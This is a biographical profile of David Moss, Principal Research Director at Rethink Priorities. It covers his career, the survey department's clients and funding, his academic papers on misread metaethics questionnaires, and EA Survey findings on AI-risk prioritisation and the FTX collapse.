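# David Moss: career and survey research at Rethink Priorities

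## Education, career and present role

David Moss is Principal Research Director of Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that advises donors, charities and policymakers on how to do more good with their money and time. He oversees its Surveys and Data Analysis department, which runs opinion polls, surveys of particular communities and experiments on how people respond to different messages. Its surveys measure how much the public fears AI and how high effective altruists rank AI risks among the world's problems.

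Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good, and then act on it. They look for large, neglected problems and then, according to *Effective altruism in depth*, an introduction on the movement's website, for solutions that others have overlooked. Much of the debate within the movement is about cause prioritisation, or which problems, such as global poverty, animal welfare or AI risk, should get more resources. Rethink Priorities does research to inform that debate, and every past employer that Moss names belongs to the movement. He is not Ian David Moss, an adviser to foundations who also writes on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site.

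### Before Rethink Priorities

Moss studied philosophy at Cambridge. Neither his staff page, Rethink Priorities' *David Moss*, nor the staff biographies the organisation has published since 2018 give the degree or the years. They all describe him as an academic researcher of moral psychology, the study of how people form moral judgements. His EA Forum profile lists his interests as "moral psychology and methodology at the intersection of psychology and philosophy", which also fairly describes his published papers on what people mean when they answer questions about morality.

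He worked for Charity Science, whose researchers assessed ways of fighting global poverty. No dates or job title are on record. The two people who later founded Rethink Priorities also had ties to this group of charities. Marcus A. Davis had co-founded Charity Science Health, and Peter Hurford (now Peter Wildeford) sat on its board.

Moss has analysed the movement's surveys since 2014, when .impact, a volunteer group that later became Rethink Charity, ran the first EA Survey. By 2017 he was also involved in Rethink Charity's study of its own results. The charity ran the Local Effective Altruism Network, which supported local groups around the world, and wanted to know what the network added that would not have happened anyway. Rethink Charity (2017) defined that value as tangible increases in engagement with the movement, such as new groups and new recruits. The team planned to use the EA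 Survey, a survey of local groups and interviews with group leaders. Richenda Herzig led the work with support from Hurford and two others, and Moss was the "internal advisor". The team expected to finish in November 2017, so Moss and Hurford were working on the same project only weeks before Rethink Priorities began.

Moss has also been a trustee of EA London and Charity Entrepreneurship, again without public dates. EA London started in 2012 as casual monthly meetings. According to EA Forum's *Effective Altruism UK (formerly EA London)*, its founder took a year out in 2016 to organise the group full-time and set it up as a registered charity, so Moss probably did not become a trustee before then. Charity Entrepreneurship, where he also worked as a research analyst, researches ideas for new charities and helps people to start them.

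### Joining Rethink Priorities

Hurford and Davis founded Rethink Priorities in January 2018 as a project of Rethink Charity and were at first its only staff. According to Rethink Priorities' *Our plans for 2019* (2018), they "made an internal hire with David Moss", who already worked for Rethink Charity, and then opened a hiring round that brought in seven researchers. That made a team of ten, with a budget of $447,000 for the coming year.

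At the end of 2018, Moss was a Senior Research Analyst at Rethink Priorities. He was also Director of Research for the whole of Rethink Charity, which housed it, with a focus on measurement and evaluation, and he held his post at Charity Entrepreneurship at the same time. Rethink Priorities was then a small operation that people fitted around other work. Hurford was still a data scientist at a software company and did not go full-time until March 2020.

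Most of the research in that first year concerned farmed and wild animals. But the team also ran the EA Survey, and its plans for 2019 included public polling on why people become vegetarian, whether the public has any interest in banning slaughterhouses, and which policies might win if campaigners put them to a popular vote. Artificial intelligence appeared once in the plan, as an example in a list of catastrophic risks. The skills that Moss's department later applied to AI came largely from work for animal advocates and from surveys of the effective altruism movement.

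In 2019 the two organisations agreed to separate. Rethink Priorities (2019) explained that sharing a legal home and operations staff had suited a project of two or three people, but made less sense as the project's share of its parent's staff and budget grew. The separation took effect in July 2020, when Rethink Priorities became a US charity with its own board. That December it introduced Moss as Principal Research Manager. By November 2021 he was Principal Research Director, the title he still holds.

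### How the survey department grew

Rethink Priorities had no survey department at first. Its December 2020 staff list has all researchers under a single heading. The November 2021 list has a separate unit for "Surveys and EA movement research", made up of Moss, the economist David Reinstein, and two new behavioural scientists, Jamie Elsey and Willem Sleegers. Reinstein had come in 2020 from the University of Exeter, where he studied charitable giving. By April 2024 Reinstein was no longer on the staff page.

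Rethink Priorities hired Elsey and Sleegers to handle a growing number of requests for public opinion surveys and to get more out of recurring projects such as the EA Survey (Rethink Priorities, 2021). The unit's name has changed along with its work, from "EA Movement Research and Surveying Department" in 2021 to "Surveys and Data Analysis" on Rethink Priorities' *Our Team* page as of April 2024.

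Elsey earned a doctorate in clinical psychology at the University of Amsterdam, where he investigated new treatments for anxiety disorders. He had also helped develop tools for statistical inference. He later built Distributr, an app that lets analysts enter ranges instead of single numbers in a cost-effectiveness estimate and see how uncertain the result is. The reports listed on Rethink Priorities' *Jamie Elsey* page include forecasts of cultured meat production and a study of malaria bednet programmes, as well as the AI polls.

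Sleegers came from academic social psychology. He took his doctorate at Tilburg University in the Netherlands and then worked there as an assistant professor. He kept an affiliation with the university after he left, according to *Willem Sleegers*, a profile on the site of Faunalytics, a research group for animal advocates. He specialises in measuring attitudes and testing what changes them, which is close to what the department does. He also supports open science, the practice of publishing data and methods so that others can check them.

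Sleegers has since left the team, leaving Moss and Elsey from the 2021 group. In March and November 2025, Rethink Priorities' *A think-and-do tank* listed both Elsey and Sleegers as Senior Behavioral Scientists. The April 2026 version lists Elsey as Senior Research Advisor and does not include Sleegers. On Bluesky, Sleegers describes himself as a methodologist at Statistics Netherlands, the Dutch national statistics office, and at Tilburg.

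### What the department sells, and to whom

The department mainly does research for organisations that have no survey staff. Rethink Priorities' *Survey and Data Analysis* offers polling, message testing, data analysis and advice on research design. In a message test, the researchers show different wordings to randomly chosen groups and compare their responses, so that a campaigner can learn which version wins more support, and among whom. Data analysis can be as routine as studying a client's web traffic.

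The publicly named early clients were mostly animal charities. In its review of the year, Rethink Priorities (2020) said it had run polls and surveys for Mercy for Animals, The Humane League and the Humane Society of the United States. It had also used polling and message testing to help a lobbying organisation, which asked to stay anonymous, improve the chances of passing "longtermist" policy, which aims to protect the long-run future. The Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports effective altruism groups and events, also commissioned research.

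Two years later, more of the work came from the movement's central organisations. Rethink Priorities (2022) counted more than 15 substantial paid commissions in twelve months from core EA and longtermist groups. Clients wanted reports on their own annual impact data, experiments on their advertisements, or surveys of whether niche audiences had heard of EA. For particular events, the team completed message tests within 24 to 48 hours. One client it could name was 1Day Sooner, which campaigns for human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine or treatment. That project studied what experts and the public think of such trials. The team also did a good deal of unpaid work, mainly extra analyses of EA Survey data and statistical advice.

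Rethink Priorities' *Surveys and Data Analysis*, the department's page as of April 2024, states that most of its work takes "the form of unpublished private commissions". This was still true in 2025, though there is no exact figure for the private share. Such secrecy is ordinary for a consultancy, and a charity that pays to find its best slogan has no reason to share it with opponents. But outsiders see only a selection of the department's findings and cannot tell how the published polls compare with the rest.

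The department is a small part of Rethink Priorities. Surveys and movement research took between 8 and 10 per cent of research time in each year from 2020 to 2022, while the organisation's total annual spending rose from about $833,000 to about $7.5 million. (The categories changed a little from year to year, and some polling for animal charities may have counted as animal welfare research.) At the end of 2022 Rethink Priorities put the department's funding gap at $1.2 million, including operating reserves and assuming no growth. The department's estimated expenses for 2025 were $355,000, about 6 per cent of the organisation's core spending, and it could use a further $305,000 for new projects. The survey team has recently had the equivalent of about 2.2 full-time staff.

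Paid commissions fund part of this work, and donors fund the rest. Rethink Priorities has disclosed grants to the organisation as a whole from Longview Philanthropy, the EA Animal Welfare Fund, the Navigation Fund and Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which also commissions research from it. The funders, and many of the clients who commission the work, belong to the movement that the department surveys or campaign on the subjects it polls about. These ties are relevant when weighing a poll, though they are not evidence that any given poll is biased.

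### Worldview Investigations and cross-cause work

Moss has at times been responsible for work other than surveys. He once managed the organisation's Wild Animal Welfare department, but no longer did by April 2024. A larger additional responsibility was the Worldview Investigations Team, which studies how to compare causes when people are unsure of both the facts and the right moral theory.

Rethink Priorities announced the Worldview Investigations Team in 2022 and put Bob Fischer, a philosopher at Texas State University, in charge. Moss was not among the first six members it introduced, and in April 2024 his forum profile still mentioned only the survey department. By August 2024 he was one of five team members, including Clatterbuck and Fischer, who invited questions from EA Forum readers. In a later version of his profile, Moss wrote that he led both the survey department and the Worldview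 Investigations Team, and by March 2025 his full title was "Principal Research Director/Director of Worldview Investigations".

His profile lists the Moral Weight Project and the CURVE sequence among the team's completed work, but both had begun before he joined, which affects how much of them can be credited to him. The Moral Weight Project, which Fischer ran, tried to estimate how much welfare animals of different species are capable of, so that a donor could compare a gain for hens or shrimps with a gain for people. Its researchers reviewed 95 traits relevant to welfare across 11 species. The CURVE sequence is a series of posts about what follows if a donor does not simply maximise expected value, the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. A donor who dislikes risk may prefer a near-certain modest benefit to a tiny chance of preventing human extinction, even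 if the latter has the higher expected value. A computer model released with the posts compares projects in different causes by repeatedly drawing random values for the uncertain inputs and calculating the spread of results.

The team's next series, CRAFT, dates from closer to his own time there. One of its two tools builds a portfolio of donations from a user's assumptions about risk and about how fast returns fall as spending rises. The other is a "moral parliament", in which a user who cannot settle on one moral theory includes several and chooses a rule for combining them. In the August 2024 discussion, a member of the team reported that approval voting gave very different recommendations from a rule that divides the money among worldviews and allocates each share according to that worldview. Another was struck by how little risk aversion was needed to move most of a portfolio towards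 animals. Moss's staff page also lists the team's research agendas on the welfare of digital minds and on a model for estimating the probability that near-future AI systems are conscious.

Moss no longer oversees the Worldview Investigations Team. He still oversees surveys, but now concentrates on cross-cause prioritisation. The usual practice in EA is to divide money between causes first and then look for the best projects within each. Cross-cause prioritisation means comparing projects from different causes directly, such as a bednet programme with a campaign for cage-free eggs or a biosecurity grant. Rethink Priorities estimates that such comparisons made up only 2 per cent of the movement's prioritisation effort in 2025.

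The most visible result so far is the Cross-Cause Fund, which Rethink Priorities launched in May 2026. It pools donations and divides them among existing charitable funds. The project team came mostly from Worldview Investigations and a newer Interdisciplinary Research Team. The researchers estimate the effect of giving each recipient fund extra money in six periods, from the next five years to more than 500 years ahead, and under eight attitudes to risk. Each "worldview" in the model assigns every period a weight between 0 and 1. To score a fund, the model multiplies the fund's effect in each period by that period's weight and adds up the results.

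When the fund launched, a reader pointed out an awkward consequence of that arithmetic. Most of the estimated benefit of preventing extinction is in the very far future, so giving the last period any weight clearly above zero makes the scores of funds that work on catastrophic risks enormous. The team accepted the point. Its recommended split draws on 14 worldviews, some of which give the far future no weight, so the split doesn't depend entirely on one number.

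Moss's two fields overlap a little. About 15 per cent of the survey team's prioritisation research has compared causes, and the rest has examined questions within a single cause.

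## Academic research on what survey answers mean

Alongside his work at Rethink Priorities, Moss has published academic papers on whether people understand survey questions as researchers meant them. His test case is the questionnaires that psychologists and philosophers have used to find out whether ordinary people are moral objectivists or relativists. Objectivists think a claim such as "stealing is wrong" is true independently of anyone's standards, while relativists think it is true only relative to the standards of some person or culture. Moss argued in 2017 that nobody could rely on the answers to these questionnaires.

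The papers do not mention Rethink Priorities, but indirect evidence leaves little doubt that their author is the same David Moss. They place him at the University of Leicester in 2017 and at Canterbury Christ Church University from 2020. PhilPeople, a directory of academic philosophers, lists them on the profile of a David Moss in Canterbury who specialises in experimental philosophy and moral psychology, which are also the research director's stated interests. The research director studied at Cambridge, and the email address on the 2020 paper is at cantab.net, a domain for Cambridge alumni. The Canterbury author also worked with Lucius Caviola, Stefan Schubert and others on *Donors vastly underestimate differences in charities' effectiveness* (2020), whose participants included effective altruists.

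### The case against closed questions

Experimental philosophers collect data on how people think, mostly through questionnaires, to inform philosophical debates. In *Experimental Philosophy, Folk Metaethics and Qualitative Methods* (2017), Moss objected that a researcher can know exactly what percentage of people chose an answer without knowing what they meant by it.

One of his examples comes from a 2008 study by the psychologists Geoffrey Goodwin and John Darley. They told participants that someone else disagreed with them about a moral statement, and offered several responses. One was that the other person "is surely mistaken", which counted as objectivist. But a relativist who thinks robbery is wrong by her own standards could sincerely choose that answer, because by those standards anyone who approves of robbery is mistaken. She would then be counted as an objectivist for making an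 ordinary moral judgement.

Pölzler and Wright (2019), in *Empirical research on folk moral objectivism*, found a related problem with the same answer. A cultural relativist thinks an act is right if it fits the culture's dominant view. A culture can have only one dominant view, so when two of its members disagree, a cultural relativist should also say that one of them is mistaken.

Moss had evidence that the misreading actually occurred. Goodwin and Darley found that "objectivist" answers correlated strongly (r = 0.84) with how much participants thought other people agreed about the issue. When the researchers changed the apparent level of agreement, the answers changed too. These results are hard to explain if participants understood the question, because the number of people who condemn murder has no obvious bearing on whether its wrongness depends on anyone's standards. The results make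 more sense if participants thought the question was whether reasonable people could disagree.

Researchers often add a comment box and exclude participants whose explanations reveal a misreading. According to Moss, participants may have misunderstood the question even if their comments don't show it. For example, someone who writes "it would be up to the person" may be a relativist, or may think that the matter has a correct answer that nobody has settled, so each person has to make a judgement call for now.

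Fixed answer options cause further problems. In more than 10 per cent of responses in the 2008 study, the participant gave an objectivist answer to one question about a statement and a relativist answer to another. Goodwin and Darley combined the answers into a score, which Moss argued could hide either a complicated view or a misunderstood question. Most surveys also omit the option that moral claims are neither true nor false, which was the most popular answer when the philosopher James Beebe included it. Some people may have no view until a researcher makes them choose one. Even among professional philosophers, 35.3 per cent answered "other" to a survey question on a different dispute about the nature of moral judgement.

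### Interviews, and the objections to them

Moss proposed semi-structured interviews as a remedy. The interviewer prepares some questions but can depart from them to ask what a person means by "mistaken" or "true". The person can ask for clarification, reject the framing, and say whether the interviewer has understood them. Moss preferred to start with open questions, such as a request for an example of a moral disagreement, and suggested that an interview might take up to an hour.

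The philosopher Antti Kauppinen had proposed that philosophers should talk to participants and point out inconsistencies in their answers. Moss rejected that approach because he wanted to know what people think now rather than what they would think after a tutorial. He admitted that his own follow-up questions could also influence people who had never considered the subject. The interviewer would also sometimes need to ask leading questions, because answers to entirely open questions may be impossible to analyse.

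He then answered three defences of surveys. The first is that the answers are close enough to people's real views. Moss replied that the errors are too large for that, and that the format gives people no way to express some views. The second is that confused people would answer haphazardly, so a clear pattern suggests that most participants understood. Moss replied that answers will also form a clear pattern if many people misread a question in the same way.

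The third defence is that another survey can check for a particular misreading. Hagop Sarkissian and colleagues found that participants gave different answers when asked whether one side must be incorrect than when asked whether one side must lack good reasons. Moss accepted that participants had told the two questions apart, but this did not establish that they had understood either as intended.

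Researchers still have to interpret interview answers such as "I'm certain that's true, but that's just my opinion." Moss wanted them to publish long quotations so that readers could dispute their interpretations. He also conceded, in a footnote, that most moral talk might fit either theory equally well, in which case even a good interviewer may be unable to tell an objectivist from a relativist.

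Moss confined the argument to studies of ordinary people's views on the nature of morality. He thought a critique of all experimental philosophy would probably fail, because a method that is poorly suited to one aim may still work for another. So the paper is not a general case against opinion polls. His department later used one of its ideas when it asked people why they rejected the CAIS statement, a 2023 declaration that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

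### How often people misread the questions

The 2017 paper contained no new data. In *Misunderstanding Metaethics* (2020), Bush and Moss tried to measure the misreading. Lance Bush, a psychology researcher at Cornell University, had been working with Moss on a pilot of the interview method.

Bush and Moss first went back to Goodwin and Darley's study, in which participants had explained why they thought the other person disagreed with them. Goodwin and Darley had excluded only 7 of 102 responses as misreadings. Bush and Moss recoded 100 of the 102. To count as correct, an explanation only had to attribute the disagreement to a difference in moral attitudes. They judged 41 per cent correct, 44 per cent incorrect and 15 per cent unclear. A typical misreading was that the other person must be imagining a bank robbery in extreme circumstances.

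The reported percentages are Bush's own, and a more lenient coder would have found fewer errors. But the gap between 7 and 44 per cent is too wide for the original exclusions to settle the matter.

Bush and Moss also used results from Beebe, who had asked people about disagreements over plain facts. When the disagreement was over whether Julius Caesar drank wine on his 21st birthday, 45 per cent of American participants answered that both sides could be correct. Only 8 per cent did so when it was over whether New York is further north than Los Angeles. Bush and Moss doubted that nearly half of Americans are relativists about whether Caesar drank wine. They thought many participants took "both can be correct" to mean that either side might be right, since nobody knows.

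A more direct question worked little better. Matthew Fisher and colleagues had asked whether there was an "objectively true" answer to a moral question, meaning one that does not depend on anybody's judgement. Bush and Moss asked 57 American workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to explain in their own words what it means for moral truth to be objective. Bush and Moss coded the answers separately and then discussed their disagreements. After this, Bush accepted 3 answers as matching the intended meaning and Moss accepted none. Both classed more than three-quarters as unintended readings. About 40 per cent of participants described something close to relativism, for example that moral truth is objective because everyone has different views.

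This test is demanding, because people can often use a word correctly without being able to define it, and the sample was small. But imprecise wording alone would not explain why so many people gave nearly the opposite of the intended meaning.

Bush and Moss concluded that repeating the old studies would not help, because a question that people misread can produce the same result every time. They suggested interviews and closer analysis of written comments instead. They had doubts about teaching participants the philosophical distinctions first, because that measures what people think after some training in philosophy. In 2021 they raised similar objections to a study of whether people regard aesthetic truths as subjective or objective.

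Other researchers have tried to improve the questionnaires. In *Folk Moral Objectivism*, Sousa, Allard and colleagues (2021), including Goodwin, added a third answer for people who were neither objectivists nor relativists. They then asked participants to justify their choice, partly to check that they had understood. The extra option deals with one of Moss's complaints, but the justifications were written, so nobody could ask participants what they meant.

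### What people think of relativists

*Signaling (in)tolerance* (2025), Moss's largest academic study, consists of a set of questionnaires and appeared in the journal *Cognition*. Moss and Andres Montealegre wrote the first draft. Moss also worked on the ideas and methods, and Montealegre analysed the data. Their co-authors were Bush, Caviola and the psychologist David Pizarro.

Earlier studies had suggested that the same person is often an objectivist about some moral issues and a relativist about others. Moss and colleagues proposed a social explanation. Saying that both sides can be right signals tolerance of disagreement, while saying that only one can be right signals the opposite. Which signal is more useful depends on the audience.

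In Study 1, 210 Mechanical Turk workers read an answer that "John" had supposedly given to an earlier survey. Half saw him answer as an objectivist, who thought that a moral disagreement could have only one correct answer, and the rest saw him answer as a relativist, who thought that each side could be correct by its own standards. Participants rated the relativist as much more tolerant, by about 1.8 standard deviations when converted from the paper's test statistics. They also rated him about 0.9 standard deviations higher on moral character and on desirability as a social partner, and 1.0 higher on empathy. Ratings of how seriously the two took morality did not clearly differ.

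In Study 2, 200 participants rated both kinds of person. They rated the relativist more favorably on the same traits, but this time they thought the objectivist took morality more seriously.

Study 3 added specific moral issues. Each of 440 participants gave an opinion on 4 moral statements from a set of 44, then rated 16 fictional people who agreed or disagreed with them and were objectivists or relativists about the issue. The table shows who received the higher rating and the approximate difference in standard deviations, again converted from the test statistics, after allowing for average differences between raters and between issues.

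| Trait | Person agrees with the rater | Person disagrees with the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Moral character | Objectivist, 0.16 | Relativist, 0.27 |
| Empathy | Relativist, 0.22 | Relativist, 0.52 |
| Tolerance | Relativist, 0.69 | Relativist, 0.75 |
| Moral seriousness | Objectivist, 0.73 | Objectivist, 0.60 |
| Desirability as a social partner | No clear difference | Relativist, 0.47 |
| Likely to think badly of people who disagree | Objectivist, 0.95 | Objectivist, 0.99 |

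Participants always saw relativists as tolerant. They preferred relativists among people who disagreed with them, but among people who agreed with them, they rated objectivists slightly higher on moral character. That small advantage seems to have come from participants who were themselves objectivists about the issue.

In Study 4, 352 people recruited through Prolific, a site for research participants, first gave their honest view of whether both sides of a moral disagreement could be right. They then answered as they would to look good to someone who agreed with them, and to someone who disagreed. They chose the relativist answer, that both sides could be right, more often for the person who disagreed. Most of this difference came from sounding more objectivist to the person who agreed, as they sounded only slightly more relativist to the person who disagreed than in their honest answers.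 When asked whether seeming tolerant or seeming committed mattered more for making a good impression, 67 per cent chose tolerant if the other person disagreed, and 21 per cent if the other person agreed.

Study 5 tested whether an audience changes people's answers when nobody has told them to make a good impression. The researchers told some of the 1,094 Prolific participants that a later participant, who either agreed or disagreed with them, would see and rate their answers. They told a control group nothing about a rater. The groups did not differ detectably in how often they chose relativism (p = 0.49 for agreement against disagreement). Moss and colleagues thought the most likely reason was that people care little about the opinion of an anonymous stranger online. That is plausible, but none of the other four studies tested for an audience effect without instructions. There is good evidence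 that people judge relativists and objectivists differently, but much weaker evidence that this is why anyone becomes one or the other.

The ratings also don't measure how Americans as a whole regard relativists, because Mechanical Turk workers are less religious than other Americans, and less religious people tend to be more relativist.

### The 2017 objections applied to the 2025 paper

The first three studies avoid part of Moss's old criticism because they mostly measure what participants think of a person who gives a certain answer, not what participants believe about morality. Moss and colleagues argued that this makes misreading less damaging. If participants hear "each can be correct" as mere politeness, their ratings still show how the remark comes across. But the findings are then about people who make that remark, who may not be relativists in the philosopher's sense.

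Misreading was common. In a supplementary version of Study 2, the fictional respondents said explicitly that their view applied to all moral issues, but 42 per cent of participants thought that at least one of them meant only some issues. The results held when the researchers excluded everyone who failed this check.

The comprehension problem had also weakened an earlier finding that fitted their theory. Sarkissian and colleagues had reported that people give more relativist answers when the disagreement is with someone from a remote or alien culture, which might be a way of showing tolerance. Moss and colleagues accepted a later argument by Sousa's team that participants simply assume such outsiders don't fully understand the act.

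Moss's criticism is a bigger problem for Studies 4 and 5, because both measure participants' own positions with the kind of question he had criticised. Study 4's findings can still hold, because people may know which answer will please an audience without understanding the philosophy behind it. In Study 5, misreading could have contributed to the null result, since participants who thought the question was whether an issue is controversial had little reason to change their answer for a different audience.

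Moss and colleagues acknowledged the general problem and suggested that people may have only a rough sense that some moral issues are more like plain facts and others more like matters of taste. None of the five studies used interviews, and Moss's PhilPeople profile lists no publication from the interview project that he and Bush were piloting in 2017.

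## Surveys of the effective altruism community

The EA Survey, which Moss helped to analyse from its first round, uses a convenience sample because there is no list of effective altruists to sample at random and no census to check the results against. The team advertises the survey wherever effective altruists are likely to see it and counts whoever chooses to answer. It is the fullest evidence on what the movement's members think, including how much they worry about AI, but nobody knows how closely the people who answer resemble those who don't.

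### The 2014 survey

*The 2014 Survey of Effective Altruists*, by Hurford, Reese and colleagues, lists Moss as one of four analysts, though Hurford did most of the work. The survey page recorded 2,408 visitors. Of these, 1,146 answered the question on whether they could be described, "however loosely", as an effective altruist, and the results cover the 813 who said yes. Some who left without answering were probably outsiders, but others may have been effective altruists who lost interest.

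Respondents had most often first heard of effective altruism on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality where AI risk is a frequent topic. It accounted for 31 per cent of the sample, about twice as many as friends did. That figure partly reflects where the team advertised the survey. Of the 813 respondents, 288 arrived through a link on LessWrong, and the team had not managed to get the charity evaluator GiveWell or the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) to share the survey. LessWrong's true share could be much lower, though its influence was real, since it also came second in a separate survey by 80,000 Hours, a careers advice charity.

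The team compared respondents who had reached the survey through different channels. Those from LessWrong were more often male and less often vegetarian. About 46 per cent of them supported work on existential risks, which threaten human extinction or a similar catastrophe, compared with 34 per cent of people the team had contacted personally. A table in the report marks this difference as statistically significant, but the team wrote in the text that there was no significant difference in causes and took that as a reason to worry less about sampling. If the table is right, that reassurance does not hold for existential risk, the cause most relevant to AI.

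As another check, the team messaged 200 randomly chosen members of the main EA Facebook group and offered them a chance to win $250, but only 28 completed the survey. Their answers did not differ significantly from those of people who had reached the survey through the group's link. But as Hurford and colleagues acknowledged, with so few replies even a gap of 19 percentage points in the share of students was not significant.

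Gregory Lewis, who had given the team feedback, thought most of the data could not be interpreted. He compared the survey to a study of Oxford's Christians that relies on clergy to publicise it. If the Catholic priest is keen and the evangelical pastor declines, Oxford's Christians will appear to be mostly Catholic and opposed to contraception. A bigger sample does not fix this. Lewis also could not tell how large the bias was, and would not have been very surprised if the survey had oversampled LessWrong users by 5 per cent or by a factor of three. He therefore treated a surprising result more as evidence about the bias than as evidence about the movement.

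He also objected that the team had dropped its published plan to study relationships within the data, such as whether the way people found the movement predicted how much they gave, and had mostly reported overall percentages instead. Uneven sampling distorts such relationships less than it distorts overall percentages. The team dropped the plan because respondents could pick several groups and causes, which made the regressions difficult.

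Moss replied that the team knew of no list or group that represented the movement, and would have used one if it existed. He thought a random sample of the Facebook group revealed little, because he had never expected its members to be typical. Lewis thought they might be typical enough on some questions, such as the balance between animals and poverty. Moss's answer explains why the team used a convenience sample, but gives no reason to trust the percentages. Lewis accepted that the survey could give minimum figures, such as for donations by effective altruists, and that comparisons between subgroups were safer.

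### Later rounds

In 2015 .impact released the survey first to the EA Facebook group and told members not to share it, so that the team could compare respondents from a known source with later ones. The two groups differed in gender and meat-eating, but not detectably in donations or top cause. The number of effective altruists in the sample almost tripled to 2,352. The summary of results thanks the whole .impact team and does not single out Moss.

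Volunteers at Rethink Charity, formerly .impact, ran the 2017 survey. In *EA Survey 2017 Series*, Ellen McGeoch and Hurford described a shorter form about donations for people who had taken part before. The team approached more than 300 people and groups and used separate links to track where respondents came from. McGeoch also reported a comparison with an independent survey of readers of SlateStarCodex, a blog popular in the movement. The EA Survey had captured those readers reasonably well, with some differences in demographics and beliefs. But the comparison can't show what share of the movement reads SlateStarCodex, and the survey's overall percentages depend on that share. Katie Gertsch and Tee Barnett, who wrote up some of the results, said that Hurford and Michael Sadowsky did the data analysis that year, so Moss may not have analyzed every round of the survey.

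Moss's part is much clearer from 2018. The forum's index of results, *Effective Altruism Survey*, shows that he posted five reports on the 2018 round, five on 2019 and six of the seven on 2020. Elsey and Sleegers posted most of the later reports, and Moss co-wrote several of them. In 2018 the team moved to commercial survey software and, as *EA Survey 2018 Series* explains, dropped the short form because it collected too little information. By 2020 the survey had become a Rethink Priorities project.

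The EA Survey drew 2,166 valid responses in 2020 and 3,567 in 2022. In December 2024, *Please Take the EA Survey 2024* (Sleegers and Moss 2024) invited anyone "at all engaged with the EA community, however loosely", but only 2,078 people took part. The share who called themselves left-wing rather than centre-left had also fallen, and one reader suspected that left-wing members had quit over the movement's scandals.

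The survey team tried to match respondents across the 2022 and 2024 surveys. It found no 2024 match for 77 per cent of left-wing respondents from 2022, compared with 73 per cent of centre-left and 74 per cent of centrist respondents. Of the left-wing respondents it did match, 27 per cent had moved to the centre-left. Changed opinions therefore explain the shift better than left-wing respondents leaving the movement, though those without a match may have either left or skipped the 2024 survey.

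Moss has continued to answer questions about representativeness. When a forum user asked whether the team could find effective altruists within a random sample of the public, he pointed to a US survey of about 6,000 people in which no more than three seemed to have any real engagement with the movement. At that rate, finding 1,000 effective altruists would take at least two million interviews. Reweighting is no easier, because the team doesn't know the community's true composition. Rethink Priorities' *Methodology*, a document on the problem, adds that the results are difficult or impossible to correct if the chance of answering is related to people's views in an unknown way.

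Moss instead uses sensitivity testing, removing a group suspected of skewing a result and checking whether the result holds. For example, the team left out everyone who had reached the survey through 80,000 Hours, and the remaining respondents still rated that organisation as very important in getting them involved. This method can test a specific concern about people who answered, but it can't account for people whom no version of the survey reached.

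### The rise of AI risk

In 2014 respondents could support several causes, and 579 chose poverty while 332 chose AI risk. A year later, 37 per cent named poverty as the top priority, and no other cause reached 10 per cent. By 2019, 42 per cent of respondents had changed their main cause since joining the movement. Rethink Charity found that most of them had moved away from global poverty and most had moved towards the long-term future and catastrophic risks. Elsey and Moss (2024) reported in *EA Survey* that global poverty and AI risk had the highest ratings in the 2022 round, with biosecurity close behind.

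Moss and Julie Pedersen analysed the 2024 answers. AI risk and global health and poverty now tied for first place, with about 70 per cent of respondents rating each a top or near-top priority. AI risk received the top rating from 35 per cent, and global health from 30 per cent. Only AI risk and animal welfare were rated higher than in 2022. Mental health had the smallest share of top or near-top ratings, at 19 per cent, according to Rethink Priorities' *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* (2025).

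Engagement in the movement was the strongest predictor of these ratings. More engaged people rated AI risk, animal welfare and building the movement higher, while less engaged people favoured global health and climate change. When respondents divided the movement's resources between broad categories, the highly engaged gave 39 per cent to longtermist causes and 30 per cent to helping people in the near term, compared with 30 and 46 per cent among the less engaged. Moss and Schmiess had already found in the 2020 round that support for longtermist causes rose with engagement.

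Rethink Priorities believes that the survey over-represents engaged people. If so, AI's tie with global health probably overstates how important AI is to everyone who loosely identifies with the movement. The figures may be closer to the views of people who work in the movement. A change in who answers the survey could also explain some of AI's rise, but not all of it, since many respondents in 2019 said they had changed causes.

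People who prioritised AI were more likely to agree that effects on the very long-term future matter most, and more likely to disagree that the movement should defer to mainstream experts. One reader asked why anyone would treat AI as a longtermist cause when many effective altruists expect the danger within ten years. The team replied that it had not classified AI that way, but that people who rated AI highly gave much more to the "longtermist" category. But that category explicitly included global catastrophic risks, so someone afraid of dying in an AI disaster in the next decade could have chosen it too. The link between prioritising AI and agreeing with the statement about the long-term future is better evidence that longtermism plays a part.

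The index lists no results from a round after 2024, so the published trend stops before the AI advances of 2025 and 2026.

### The FTX questions

In November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of the movement's largest donors and best-known supporters. The 2022 EA Survey was already open, and CEA worked with Rethink Priorities to add questions about the crisis. CEA's *Announcing FTX Community Response Survey* (2022) said the questions would give a "broad but shallow" picture of how members felt. Using the existing survey saved respondents time and let the analysts compare groups.

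In all, 1,312 people answered. Of these, 1,012 did so within the main survey, and 300 had already completed that survey and filled in a separate form. Moss and Sleegers wrote up the results for Rethink Priorities in March 2023.

| Statement | Agreed |
|---|---|
| The crisis gave me concerns about EA's central organisations | 58% |
| The crisis gave me concerns about the EA community and its norms | 55% |
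| The crisis gave me concerns about the leaders of central organisations | 48% |
| The crisis gave me concerns about EA principles or philosophy | 25% |
| The community has responded well so far | 47% |
| The community should spend significant time on this, at the cost of other priorities | 47% |
| I want the community to look very different as a result | 39% |
| I am less likely to associate myself with EA publicly | 38% |

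Most respondents still believed in the ideas of effective altruism but had doubts about its institutions. Nearly a third had substantially lost trust in public figures or leaders. Respondents who favoured longtermist causes were less concerned than those who favoured global poverty and mental health. One forum user complained that phrases such as "very different" were too strong and discouraged people from choosing the ends of the scale, so the 39 per cent may understate the demand for change.

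Respondents rated their satisfaction with the community about half a point lower on a ten-point scale than they remembered it being before the crisis. People who answered the survey later also reported lower satisfaction. Less engaged people tend to answer later, which could have produced this pattern, but satisfaction fell at every level of engagement. Sleegers accepted that the design was poorly suited to proving cause and effect, but argued that the separate pieces of evidence supported the same conclusion.

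About 80 per cent of people who were offered the FTX questions agreed to answer them, close to the 83 per cent who had accepted other optional questions before the crisis. Women and non-binary people, who were more critical, had been more willing than men to answer the earlier questions but were less willing to answer those about FTX, so the published results may be slightly too favourable.

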